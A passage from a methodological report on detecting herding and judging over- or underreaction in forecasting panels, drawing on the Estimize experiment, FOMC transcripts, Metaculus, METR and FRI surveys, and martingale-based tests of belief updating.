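The ratio is unreliable when the event has little effect, because both differences are then close to zero. It is also less precise with fewer questions. With 20 members in each arm, ten questions of each kind and individual noise of 0.6, as in the earlier example, κ would have a standard error of about 0.1, so an estimate of 0.5 would be consistent with values from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. With one question of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.3, and the same estimate would be consistent with almost any value between 0 and 1.

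### What the visible arm should see

Members must not choose their own arm, because people who want to see the consensus may know less about the question. Organisers should also check that the people who answer the second survey are similar across arms.

The formula also requires that forecasters in the visible arm see that arm's average, and that organisers keep this average up to date. The table shows what happens with other displays when the true κ is 0.5, λ is 0.4 and the arms are the same size.

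| Number shown to the visible arm | Visible arm's difference-in-differences | κ according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Its own current average | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The whole panel's current average | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| The hidden arm's current average | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| The average from before the event | 0.40 | 0 |

The whole panel's average rises less because half of its members aren't responding to one another. Showing the hidden arm's average can still be a good design if the researcher changes the formula. The visible arm moved 0.2 more than the hidden arm after seeing a change of 0.4, a ratio of 0.5.

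Members also need time to respond to one another. In the earlier example of weekly surveys, the difference-in-differences had reached only 0.7 by the third week, and a researcher who stopped there would estimate κ at 0.43.

Organisers who don't want to hide the consensus from anyone can show different members different true summaries of the forecasts. If five forecasts are 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 70%, their median is 20% and their mean is 30%, a gap of 0.54 in log-odds. If members who see the mean end up 0.2 higher in log-odds than members who see the median, their forecasts moved by 0.37 for each unit of difference in the number shown. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2025) calls this an active control. The hidden arm is a passive control, because its members get no information.

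He shows that standard estimates of how beliefs affect decisions give more weight to people who change their beliefs more. In five of the six studies he re-examined, the plain average effect was larger than the standard estimate. A similar problem arises when a researcher regresses members' movement on their distance from the consensus. If half the members start 0.5 from the consensus and move 60% of the way, and the other half start 1.5 away and move only 20% of the way because they have better reasons for their views, the average is 40%. The regression gives 24% because it puts more weight on the distant members.

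### Herding that leaves the average unchanged

The model assumes that members add some of the consensus's movement to their own response to the event. They may instead compromise between the two. Suppose three members would have moved by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on their own, but each goes halfway to the average of 0.4. They move by 0.25, 0.4 and 0.55, so the average is still 0.4. The triple difference would be zero even though every member gave the consensus half the weight.

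The researcher should therefore also compare how much members disagree within each arm. In this example, seeing the consensus halves the spread of the changes. If members wanted to stand apart, seeing it would widen the spread.

Compromise can also slow the visible arm's response. In the first survey after the release, its members still see the old consensus, so they revise their forecasts by 0.2 instead of 0.4. The formula then gives a κ of −1, which looks like anti-herding, though the members are staying close to an outdated consensus. If nothing else happens, their average total change since the release will be 0.3 at the next survey and 0.35 at the one after that.

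### The Estimize experiment

Estimize is a website where analysts, students and other volunteers forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Before forecasting, users could view a page with past earnings, the Wall Street consensus, the Estimize consensus and other users' forecasts. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang used the site's records to identify users who had viewed this page for more than five seconds.

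Da and Huang studied 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. Users who had looked at the page showing other people's forecasts made errors that were about 0.7 cents a share smaller, or 0.3 cents smaller when Da and Huang compared the same user's forecasts with and without looking. But for 59% of announcements, the average forecast of the users who hadn't looked was more accurate than the average of those who had. Users chose whether to look, however, so those who didn't may simply have had better private information.

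Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. They randomly selected companies, then randomly selected some of the visitors to each company's page and hid the current Estimize forecasts and consensus from them. They matched each "blind" forecast with the closest one in the sequence by a user who could see this information, provided the two were no more than 24 hours apart. They kept the 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs. About 27% of the forecasters in each group were professionals, and the groups had similar records of accuracy. Users with the blind page were more likely to make a forecast, so they don't seem to have forecast only when they felt sure.

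Individual forecasts were again more accurate when users could see the others, by about 0.2 cents. They also varied less, with a standard deviation about 11% lower, though this difference was only borderline significant. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this, but a plain sign test gives about 0.02, which is decent but far from overwhelming evidence.

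They also tested each announcement separately by removing one forecaster at a time and checking whether the same average was still better. The blind average was significantly better for 58 announcements and the other average for 38. However, removing one forecast out of 24 hardly changes an average, so this test makes nearly every difference look significant.

Da and Huang measured the weight users gave to their private information by regressing each forecast's error on its distance from the consensus. The slope was 0.67 for blind forecasts and 0.56 for forecasts made with the consensus visible. In their model, these slopes mean that users gave private information about 3.0 and 2.3 times the best weight for someone who knew the consensus. Noise would also raise both slopes, so the true excess may be smaller. Da and Huang call the difference between the groups herding. In this report's terms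 it looks more like learning from others, because users who could see the consensus still seem to have given it too little weight.

In a pilot with 13 companies, users made a blind forecast, after which they could immediately see the other forecasts and revise their own. A regression suggests they moved about 53% of the way to the consensus. But it has only 104 observations, and the 13 companies had about 500 forecasters, so it probably leaves out most users who didn't revise. If so, the average user moved much less. Users didn't move like this towards the Wall Street consensus, which they had been able to see all along.

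By the same leave-one-out test, the average of the blind forecasts was better than the average of the revised forecasts for ten of the 13 companies, worse for two and equal for one. Many of the differences were tiny. For Apple, the blind average was wrong by 7.44 cents and the revised average by 7.45 cents.

Forecasters behaved similarly in the prediction market experiment described in *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (2014). A random half of them had to estimate a range before they could see the market's history. Their first trades were closer to the market than their estimates had been, and they traded much like the other half. The researchers didn't consider this a bias, because following earlier trades did not make forecasts less accurate and may have made them more accurate.

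### Better individuals, worse averages

Seeing other forecasts can improve every forecaster's accuracy and still make their average worse. Da and Huang explain this with an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose a company will earn £10 million and two analysts would independently forecast £7 million and £12 million. Their average is £9.5 million, an error of £0.5 million. If the second analyst sees the first forecast and moves halfway towards it, she forecasts £9.5 million. Her own error falls from £2 million to £0.5 million, but the first analyst's mistake now affects both forecasts, so the average drops to £8.25 million and its error more than triples to £1.75 million.

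This can happen even when people learn from others perfectly. Suppose ten people with equally good private estimates forecast in turn, each giving the average of her own estimate and all the earlier estimates. The tenth forecast is as accurate as the average of ten independent estimates. But the average of all ten forecasts gives the first person's estimate a weight of 29% and the last person's only 1%, so its mean squared error is 71% larger than with blind forecasts. The 2015 draft of *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* contains a more general proof that following earlier forecasts makes the group average less accurate in this kind of sequence.

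A panel can get both benefits by collecting blind forecasts for its published average and then showing members one another's forecasts. Estimize adopted a blind platform in November 2015. Its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's for 57% of companies before the experiment and 64% after the change. This comparison wasn't randomised, and the improvement was smaller and not significant at the 5% level among companies with more than 30 forecasts.

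Da and Huang also studied influential users, whom they identified partly by how often other users viewed them. People gave less weight to their own information when they could see these users' forecasts, although influential users were no more accurate than anyone else. The final consensus was less accurate when influential users had forecast above the earlier consensus while the company's share price was falling. Early optimism from a few prominent members could mislead an AI panel in a similar way.

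### Estimation tasks

Psychologists and computer scientists have studied the same problem with simpler tasks, such as guessing how many objects are in a picture. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* cites a well-known 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues for the concern that social influence leads to herding and makes groups less accurate. It also cites researchers who think seeing other people's answers gives people a sensible starting point.

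Some results support the more optimistic view, at least for individuals. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment in which people in groups of six guessed a proportion on a scale from 0 to 100. Their median error was 11.9 before they interacted, 10.0 in the second round and 9.8 in the third, so most of the improvement came after the first exchange. But people may also improve by thinking about a question twice, so attributing the whole fall to social influence would require a comparison group that guesses repeatedly without seeing other people's guesses.

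Others emphasise the danger of false agreement. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that if a group starts out biased, its members' estimates bunch more tightly around the wrong value after they see one another's answers. The researchers propose using people's resistance to influence to improve the group's estimate. A forecasting panel could measure resistance by how far each member moves from a blind forecast to a revised one. Resistance may indicate good private information, but it could also be stubbornness.

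Both sides may be right about different questions. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence on the wisdom of the crowd* argues that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and five people guess 60, 80, 100, 120 and 640. Their mean is 200 and their median is 100. If everyone sees the median and moves halfway towards it, the mean improves to 150. If everyone instead sees the mean and moves halfway towards it, the mean stays at 200 and the median worsens to 150. If the jar held 200 sweets, showing the median would make the mean less accurate, and showing the mean would make the median more accurate.

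Estimates of when AI will reach a milestone can be just as uneven, so organisers should decide before the study whether to show the mean or the median. They should also be careful about what else they show, since *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites earlier work in which people's predictions got worse after they learned how confident others were.

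### Firms that avoid the consensus

Business people may respond to a consensus by moving away from it. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* (2021) uses an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts in which the organisers controlled what participants learned about the consensus. In the studies of professional forecasters, researchers had to guess which consensus people knew when they made their forecasts. The firms showed a significant tendency to anti-herd, which weakened as inflation fell. The paper's interpretation is that people who pay more attention to inflation respond too strongly to the consensus.

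If a forecasting panel behaved like this, the visible arm would move less than the hidden arm on the affected questions. With λ at 0.4 and κ at −0.25, the visible arm's difference-in-differences would be 0.32. The link with attention could matter after a salient event, when forecasters pay most attention. But controlling what people see doesn't remove the noise that can look like anti-herding. Firms may also differ from AI specialists, because firms set prices themselves and have their own evidence about inflation.

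### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Forecasters may also behave differently when other people can see what they say. In 1993, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, learned that the public could read transcripts of its meetings after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) treated this as a natural experiment.

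Transparency could have two opposite effects. It could make members prepare better because outsiders will judge their work (the discipline effect), and it could make them avoid saying things that might make them look foolish (the conformity effect). Less disagreement after the change would not show which effect was at work, because members who had all studied the same figures carefully might also agree more.

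Hansen and colleagues used computer programs that sort words into topics to measure what members talked about, and found large changes after 1993. They then used a difference-in-differences design based on the theory of career concerns, in which people act partly to improve how others rate their ability. The theory implies that transparency should affect people more if their reputations are less secure. They found evidence of both discipline and conformity.

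To compare the two effects, they measured whether a member's contributions affected what colleagues later discussed. Members who responded most to transparency became more influential, which suggests that the discipline effect was stronger. Influence is an imperfect measure of information, though, since colleagues may take up a topic because it is safe. The same researchers included both sides of the result in the title of their LSE USAPP blog post, *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed though sterile internal debate* (2015).

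The committee's votes suggest more conformity, at least among some members. Calomiris (2020) reports 208 dissents by Federal Reserve governors and 241 by the presidents of its regional banks between 1957 and 2013. Presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents from 1994 to 2013. Governors' dissents therefore fell from about 5.5 a year before 1994 to 0.2 afterwards, while presidents' fell only from about 4.6 to 3.6. The transcripts covered both groups, so publication alone doesn't explain the difference. Calomiris thinks that members settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. If so, their votes may have changed more than their opinions.

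Publishing the transcripts added an outside audience, but committee members could always hear one another, so the change differed from showing or hiding a consensus. A forecasting panel could study both by randomizing whether each member sees the consensus and whether her forecasts are published under her name. If members stayed closer to the consensus only when their names were public, reputation would be a better explanation than information.

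### What the hidden arm still learns

Members of the hidden arm will still come across other people's opinions in the press and online, and some may hear from colleagues in the visible arm. If they have a social weight of their own, κₕ, the formula gives

estimated κ = (κ − κₕ) / (1 − κₕ)

Suppose the true κ is 0.5 in the visible arm and 0.2 in the hidden arm. With λ at 0.4, the hidden arm's difference-in-differences is 0.5 instead of 0.4. The researcher then estimates κ at 0.375 and λ at 0.5, so she underestimates the influence of other forecasters and overestimates the response to the event. Similarly, users with the blind page in the Estimize experiment could still see the Wall Street consensus. Surveying members early and asking which forecasts they saw would reduce the problem but not remove it.

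Chatbots may also influence both arms, because if members of each ask the same AI system about a question, its errors may enter all their forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested for chatbot influence on Metaculus. The community's forecasts tended to move towards language models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20, but the correlation disappeared after adjusting for the tendency of both to move towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect, so it doesn't rule out chatbot influence.

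Seeing the consensus can also give members real information. In *Overconfident forecasters and the impact of inflation information*, a randomised survey experiment with managers, Natoli and Sonti (2026) explain that average forecasts respond slowly when people have poor information, and that an informative public signal speeds up the response. A consensus can be such a signal, so members who see it may move their forecasts further simply because they know more.

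The display may affect forecasts even if no one trusts it. Suppose members who study the release raise their forecasts by 0.8. Only half the hidden arm has noticed the release, but in the visible arm a sudden jump in the consensus prompts everyone to read the technical report. The differences are again 0.8 and 0.4, and κ comes out at 0.5, even though no member gave weight to a colleague's number. Asking members when they read the report would help detect this.

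### What Metaculus hides

Metaculus hides the community forecast "for a while" after a question opens, according to its *FAQ*, because the first few predictions might otherwise influence later ones too much. The site then shows a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) reports that users also see the quartiles, which indicate how much other forecasters disagree.

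Metaculus's scoring used to give people a reason to follow the community forecast without believing it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argued that the rules rewarded copying the community on every question. One of its authors, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by doing so. Metaculus has since replaced those points with other scores, including one that compares forecasters with one another and one that compares them with a fixed baseline. Copying should still do well on the baseline score because the community forecast is usually good.

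No published study seems to use the hidden period to measure herding. A researcher with the individual forecasts could calculate the hidden consensus and compare revisions just before and just after Metaculus revealed it. Suppose users who revise on the last hidden day close 10% of the gap between their forecast and the consensus, and users who revise on the first visible day close 40%. Noise and shared news could produce the first 10%, so seeing the consensus would account for roughly the other 30 percentage points.

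This comparison has weaknesses that random assignment would avoid. Users who return on the day of the reveal may do so to see the consensus, and those who forecast early may be unusually interested in the question. Users can also hide the community forecast from themselves at any time, which creates the same problem as choosing whether to look at the Estimize page. People may also reveal their forecasts in comments.

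The hidden period also comes at the beginning of a question, so it would be useful for studying a model release only if Metaculus had opened suitable questions shortly before the release. Randomly varying the length of the period would make the results more convincing. Forecasts on some questions would then still be hidden when a release happened, while those on similar questions were already visible. The researcher could compare changes on questions affected and unaffected by the release in both groups.

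## Judging how large an update the event justified

A forecaster in the hidden arm doesn't respond to the panel's consensus, but she can still update too much or too little. In the earlier example, the release alone moved the hidden arm by 0.4 in log-odds. Whether 0.4 was right depends on how strong the evidence in the release was. Organisers can't measure that strength directly, so they need something to compare the update with.

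### Forecasts stated before the event

One option is to ask members in advance how they would respond to an event. Suppose a member puts 20% on a milestone and says she would put 27% on it if a company released a model that passed a certain test. The company does so, and she then reports 40%. In log-odds, she moved by 0.98 instead of the 0.39 she had predicted. If she learned only that the model had passed the test, she should have reported 27% under Bayes' rule.

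Herding could explain the extra 0.59, but so could several other things:

- Other news arrived between the surveys. Unaffected questions help with news that moves everything, but not with a second AI story in the same month.
- The model did more than the condition described. She may have imagined a narrow pass, and the model got every answer right.
- She gave the hypothetical question ten seconds' thought and the real event a whole evening.
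- She learned from other forecasters, or herded. Comparing the visible and hidden arms shows how much they influenced her.
- She overreacted to the event's vividness.
- One or both of her answers contained noise, which should mostly average out across the panel.

Supposing that something is true also seems to affect people's other beliefs less than learning it, according to three experiments in *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012). A panel whose members had never met might therefore say 27% when asked to suppose the event, and give a higher figure after it happened. It isn't clear from the experiments which answer is better, since people may give too little weight to imagined evidence or too much to real evidence.

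Organisers can at least check that the advance answers are consistent, since a forecast of 20% should already allow for the chance of the release. If the member gives the release a 50% chance, 27% with the release implies 13% without it. If she gives it more than about a 74% chance, her answers contradict each other, because the forecast without the release would have to be below zero. Organisers should therefore ask for the current forecast, the chance of the release, and the forecasts with and without it. They should also ask for separate conditional forecasts for a weak, a strong and an astonishing result.

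A member who updates exactly as she said she would may still be wrong, because someone who overrates model releases will probably overrate them in advance too. The comparison shows only whether she kept to her earlier view of the evidence.

### The METR pilot

In 2025, METR, which measures what AI systems can do by themselves, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected conditional forecasts about AI in a pilot survey. The participants were eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site. They estimated the probability that AI progress would roughly triple in speed, meaning that "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with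 better algorithms, so a model trained with twice the computing power, using algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, counts as a fourfold increase.

| Median probability of the acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.03 | 0.93 |

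If such a result arrived and the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, the rise would match the update they had said they would make, so herding would not be needed to explain it. A rise to 18% after a lesser result would be harder to justify. Both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027.

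The experts' tiny change is puzzling. They may have already expected the month-long result, or, with eight experts, individual changes may not have shown up in the median.

The survey also covered four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. This gap remained when both groups supposed a threefold acceleration, but METR found that the relative changes in their forecasts were similar. People can disagree greatly about how likely an event is and still roughly agree on how much a piece of evidence should change their forecasts, and organisers need only that second kind of agreement to judge an update.

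METR doesn't report surveying the pilot's participants again after a real event, so nobody can compare what they said they would do with what they did. The hypothetical results were also quite unlike an ordinary model release, which might bring better scores on a dozen tests but no month-long research project. METR warns that some medians are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and that some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently.

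*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* has a larger sample, with 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. When the experts supposed that large language models had several new capabilities, the median rose to 1.5%, an increase of 1.62 in log-odds. However, if a new model had only some of those capabilities, the organisers wouldn't know how much of that increase to expect.

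### A laboratory trial with a repeat survey

FRI has come closer to the full design in biology. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use LLMs available in mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters predicted the results beforehand. Their median forecasts were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete all three core tasks, but 6.6% and 5.2% did.

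The forecasters also estimated the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters did regard such trials as evidence about the risk. Their median estimate was 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did.

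This was a good event to study because it had a known date and a result that surprised most people. But the forecasters learned the trial's results and one another's forecasts at the same time. Their risk estimates converged markedly, and Parry and colleagues attribute this to both kinds of information. Including a group that saw only the trial's results would have separated the two effects.

Another comparison suggests that surprise wasn't the only influence. Forecasters who predicted the trial well had less reason to change their minds, yet 6 of the 15 most accurate (40%) lowered their estimate of the risk, the same share as among all 65. Other people's forecasts or three months of other news might explain this. But 15 is a small group, and even these forecasters may have expected more from the LLMs than the trial found.

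Medians also can't show whether each forecaster moved as she had said she would. Researchers would have to compare each forecaster's second forecast with her earlier conditional forecast to find out.

### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

Another approach needs no advance statements. A sensible forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she is at 20% and expects to be at 30% by December, she already has reason to think that 20% is too low. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale:

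expected next forecast = current forecast

The forecast can still move under this rule. For example, a forecaster at 20% might have an even chance of going to 30% or 10%. The rule applies to the average change in probability, not in log-odds. In log-odds, those two moves are +0.54 and −0.81, which average −0.14 even though the forecaster is doing nothing wrong.

The property links how much a forecaster moves to how much she learns. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by the squared change in the probability p and uncertainty by p(1−p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule from a correct starting point,

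expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

At the time of the first forecast, 2p − 1 is fixed and the expected value of p − q is zero, so the expression is zero on average. For example, the forecaster who goes from 20% to 30% or 10% has a movement of 0.01 either way. Her uncertainty starts at 0.16 and ends at 0.21 or 0.09, so it falls by 0.01 on average, the same as her movement.

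Now suppose a panel goes from 20% to 40% after a model release and is back at 20% six months later. The movement is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, but uncertainty is 0.16 at both the start and the end. The panel moved twice without becoming more certain, which looks like an overreaction that it later reversed.

But a perfectly rational forecaster could move from 20% to 40% and back to 20% more than a third of the time. Starting from 20%, she might have an even chance of going to 40% or to zero. From 40%, she might have a 75% chance of returning to 20% and a 25% chance of becoming certain that the milestone will happen. Both steps satisfy the martingale property, since her expected next forecast equals her current one, and the chance of this path is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. Perhaps the release and a later failure were both real evidence.

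A single series of forecasts has to be extraordinary to prove anything by itself. Under a bound that Augenblick and Rabin derive, a rational forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.2 by the time the question resolves. To reach that, she would have to swing from 20% to 40% and back about 27 times. They also show that a single series can't prove underreaction, however little it moves, because some questions produce only tiny changes until the end.

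### Testing many series together

With many series, researchers can average movement minus the fall in uncertainty and test whether that average differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 20% should produce 0.16 of movement on average by the time it resolves, so organisers would need about 19 such questions. Even then, the test can miss modest errors. In simulations of forecasters who gave each signal 1.2 times its proper weight, it detected the error 10% of the time with ten series and 62% of the time with a hundred.

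Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement in the forecasts was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only 4.6% too much during sports matches, and 1.2% once very small trades were left out. Averaging many people's opinions may cancel some of the excess, but incentives could also matter, since bettors stand to lose money and the forecasters were paid only for taking part.

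Noise creates excess movement too. If a member's answers vary randomly by 5 percentage points, the noise adds an average of 0.005 to the movement from each revision, as much as a real change of 7 points. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that noise alone could explain their result only if it were about 13 points near 50%, an amount they consider implausible. In a quiet quarter, when real changes are only two or three points, much less noise than that would outweigh them.

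The test works with a panel's unresolved questions and with infrequent surveys, since a forecaster who reports every three months should satisfy the same equation as one who reports daily. It can't identify the cause of excess movement. A member who follows an excitable crowd up and down may look like one who is excitable herself, so researchers would need to compare the visible and hidden arms to tell them apart. The test also can't detect errors in revisions that start from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

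Judging whether a forecast of a date moved too much also requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. The equivalent rule for dates is that expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance. Suppose a member's expected date for a milestone goes from 2045 to 2035 and back. If her standard deviation was 15 years at the start, her variance was 225, so her total squared movement should average 225 by the time the milestone arrives. The two ten-year moves already account for 200. If her standard deviation was 30 years, her variance was 900, and the same moves would be unremarkable.

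### Predictable worry about AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the idea to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He describes how many people who hadn't worried about existential risk from misaligned AI become much more worried after trying an impressive new system such as GPT-4. Carlsmith accepts that this makes sense if AI improved faster than they expected, or if they got other unexpected evidence, such as worried experts resigning. But anyone who can foresee that the next model will alarm them should be more alarmed today.

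The martingale property limits the chance a forecaster can consistently give to becoming much more worried later. If she puts 1% on a catastrophe, she can give at most a 10% chance that she will ever put 10% on it, and at most a 2% chance that she will ever put 50% on it. If she thinks she will probably be at 10% after two more releases, 1% is not her real estimate.

This argument can fail for a single question whose forecasts rise steadily, such as one about an AI milestone on Metaculus, because the rise may be a run of surprises. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI progress has a 10% chance of stalling in any quarter, in which case the milestone won't happen. She starts at 20%. After each quarter without a stall, she should raise her forecast by a ninth, first to 22.2%, then to 24.7%. After ten such quarters she is at 57%, and none of her ten increases was an error. The chance of ten quarters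 without a stall was 35%. Her revisions look predictable only because the large drop that would have balanced them didn't happen.

Looking at more AI questions doesn't help much, because one surprise about the pace of progress can move them all. An outsider may also be able to predict a panel's revisions when its members can't, even if the panel has made no mistake. For example, a company's staff know how well an unreleased model performs, so they can foresee that it will impress the panel.

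Organisers could test Carlsmith's point more directly by asking members what they expect their own forecast to be in six months. A member who currently forecasts 20% and answers 30% has contradicted herself, whatever happens later. If she answers 20% and her forecast then rises in four surveys in a row, her forecasts may still be wrong, but she didn't expect them to rise.

### Errors and revisions

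Once questions resolve, researchers can compare revisions with outcomes, as Allayioti and Garratt did for exchange rates. The usual regression is

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

Suppose a panel moved from 20% to 40% on many yes-or-no questions, and 30% of the events happened. After rising 20 points, the forecasts were 10 points too high on average. If forecasts that weren't revised had no average error, b is −0.5. A negative b means that forecasters overreacted, and a positive b means that they underreacted. The justified revision is (1 + b) times the actual revision, which here is half of it, or 10 points.

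The result depends on whether researchers use individual forecasts or the consensus. Suppose many people estimate a quantity such as next year's growth, and each has a private signal exactly as reliable as what everyone already knew. The best weight on that signal is then one half. The table shows what the regression results would be if nobody saw anyone else's forecast.

| Weight each person gives her private signal | b from individual forecasts | b from the consensus |
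|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (too little) | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 (too much) | −0.17 | 0.67 |

In the last row, every individual overreacts but the consensus underreacts. Private errors cancel in the average, so the average forecast should move further than a cautious individual's. Researchers should use individual forecasts to judge whether members overreacted. The consensus regression is better for deciding whether to adjust the panel's published number. The two methods should give similar answers after a public event that everyone understands the same way, because there is less private information to pool.

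Noise causes the same problem as in the exchange-rate forecasts. A member's passing mood affects both her revision and her error, which makes b more negative. Regressing her error on the other members' average revision would remove her personal noise. It wouldn't remove a mood that the whole panel shared, but the regression is partly meant to detect shared moods that are unjustified.

A single event gives little evidence on b, even if many questions resolve. One later breakthrough by another company could bring many milestones forward, and the panel would seem to have underreacted to the first release on all of them at once. Researchers need events from several periods, including some that were followed by disappointment.

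Checking forecasts against outcomes also takes time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament that 169 people took part in between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had resolved, covering risks from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on them overall. A panel that forecasts milestones for 2035 can't wait until then to find out whether it overreacted to an event, so it needs some questions that close within months.

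### Whether following the consensus helped

Outcomes can also show whether members herded or learned from others, because they reveal how much weight the consensus deserved. Suppose many members privately forecast 20% for events on which the consensus is 50%, and 32% of those events happen. The members should have moved 12 of the 30 points toward the consensus, giving it a weight of 0.4. Those who moved only to 26% learned too little from others, and those who moved to 41% herded.

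Forecasters can herd and still become more accurate. The members who moved from 20% to 41% herded, but their distance from the correct 32% fell from 12 points to 9. Under squared error, moving towards the consensus improves accuracy on average until the weight given to it is twice what it should be. An organiser who checks only whether accuracy improved could easily miss the herding.

Researchers can estimate the right weight by regression:

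outcome − private forecast = a + w × (consensus − private forecast) + noise

They can then compare w with the share of the gap that members closed. The private forecast must be made after the event. If it was made before the release and the consensus after it, a member who moves towards the consensus may just be responding to the same news, and w will include the value of the release. A survey can avoid this by having members forecast without seeing the consensus, then showing it to them and asking them to forecast again.

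One value of w won't suit every member. A member who has tested the model herself should probably give the consensus less weight than a colleague who has only read the headlines. Researchers could estimate w separately for members with good and bad records, although they would need many resolved questions for each group. Researchers could also find that members should follow one another more. In the Estimize experiment, users seemed to give the consensus too little weight even when they could see it.

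### Overreaction and underreaction in experiments

In a laboratory, researchers create the evidence themselves, so they know exactly how large an update it justifies. The results are mixed. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) note that people tend to overreact to recent news when asked to forecast, but usually underreact when asked to infer an underlying state. They ran online experiments to test whether the kind of question causes this difference.

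Participants learned about a "firm" drawn from a pool of good and bad ones. A good firm's monthly stock price growth averaged 100 and a bad firm's averaged 0, with the same random variation around each. After seeing one month's growth, participants answered an inference question (how likely is the firm to be good?) and, in another part of the experiment, a forecasting question (what growth do you expect next month?). The two questions have the same correct number as their answer, because a firm with a 67% chance of being good has expected growth of 0.67 × 100 + 0.33 × 0 = 67.

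| Share of answers | Inference | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Moved too little | 61% | 40% |
| Moved too far | 24% | 54% |
| Did not move at all | 30% | 22% |

The forecasts were worse because many people took shortcuts. Suppose growth was 120 this month and the correct forecast for next month was 67. In about 20% of forecasts, participants answered as if the firm were certainly good, which here would mean answering 100. In another 12%, they simply repeated the signal, which here would mean answering 120. Showing participants their own inference answers while they forecast hardly reduced the gap, so they weren't just making arithmetic mistakes. They took these shortcuts less often when asked about growth in an earlier month instead of a future one.

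An AI panel gets both kinds of question. "Has this company found a much better training method?" is about the present state of the world, while "Will AI reach this milestone by 2030?" is about a future outcome. If the experiment's results apply to experts, the same release could lead panel members to update too little on the first question and too much on the second. Organisers could ask both questions, ask for the probability of the milestone with and without the new method, and check whether the answers are consistent. However, the experiment's participants, unlike experts, had a single number to interpret and complete information about how it arose. Fan and colleagues also report evidence of the same shortcuts in surveys of professional forecasters, but they describe it as suggestive.

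Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A panel might move its forecast by 0.4 in log-odds when the evidence justifies 0.2, but by only 2 when the evidence justifies 3. Organisers therefore can't measure how much members overreacted to an impressive but uninformative demonstration and apply the same correction to every later release. After a decisive result, that correction could shrink a response that was already too small.

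### Language models as a reference

A language model could in principle show how far the news alone should move a forecast. Researchers would give it the question, record its probability, add the news and record the probability again. The model wouldn't see the panel's forecasts and would have no reputation to protect with the panel. If its forecast rose from 20% to 30% while the panel's rose from 20% to 40%, the panel's extra 10 points would need another explanation.

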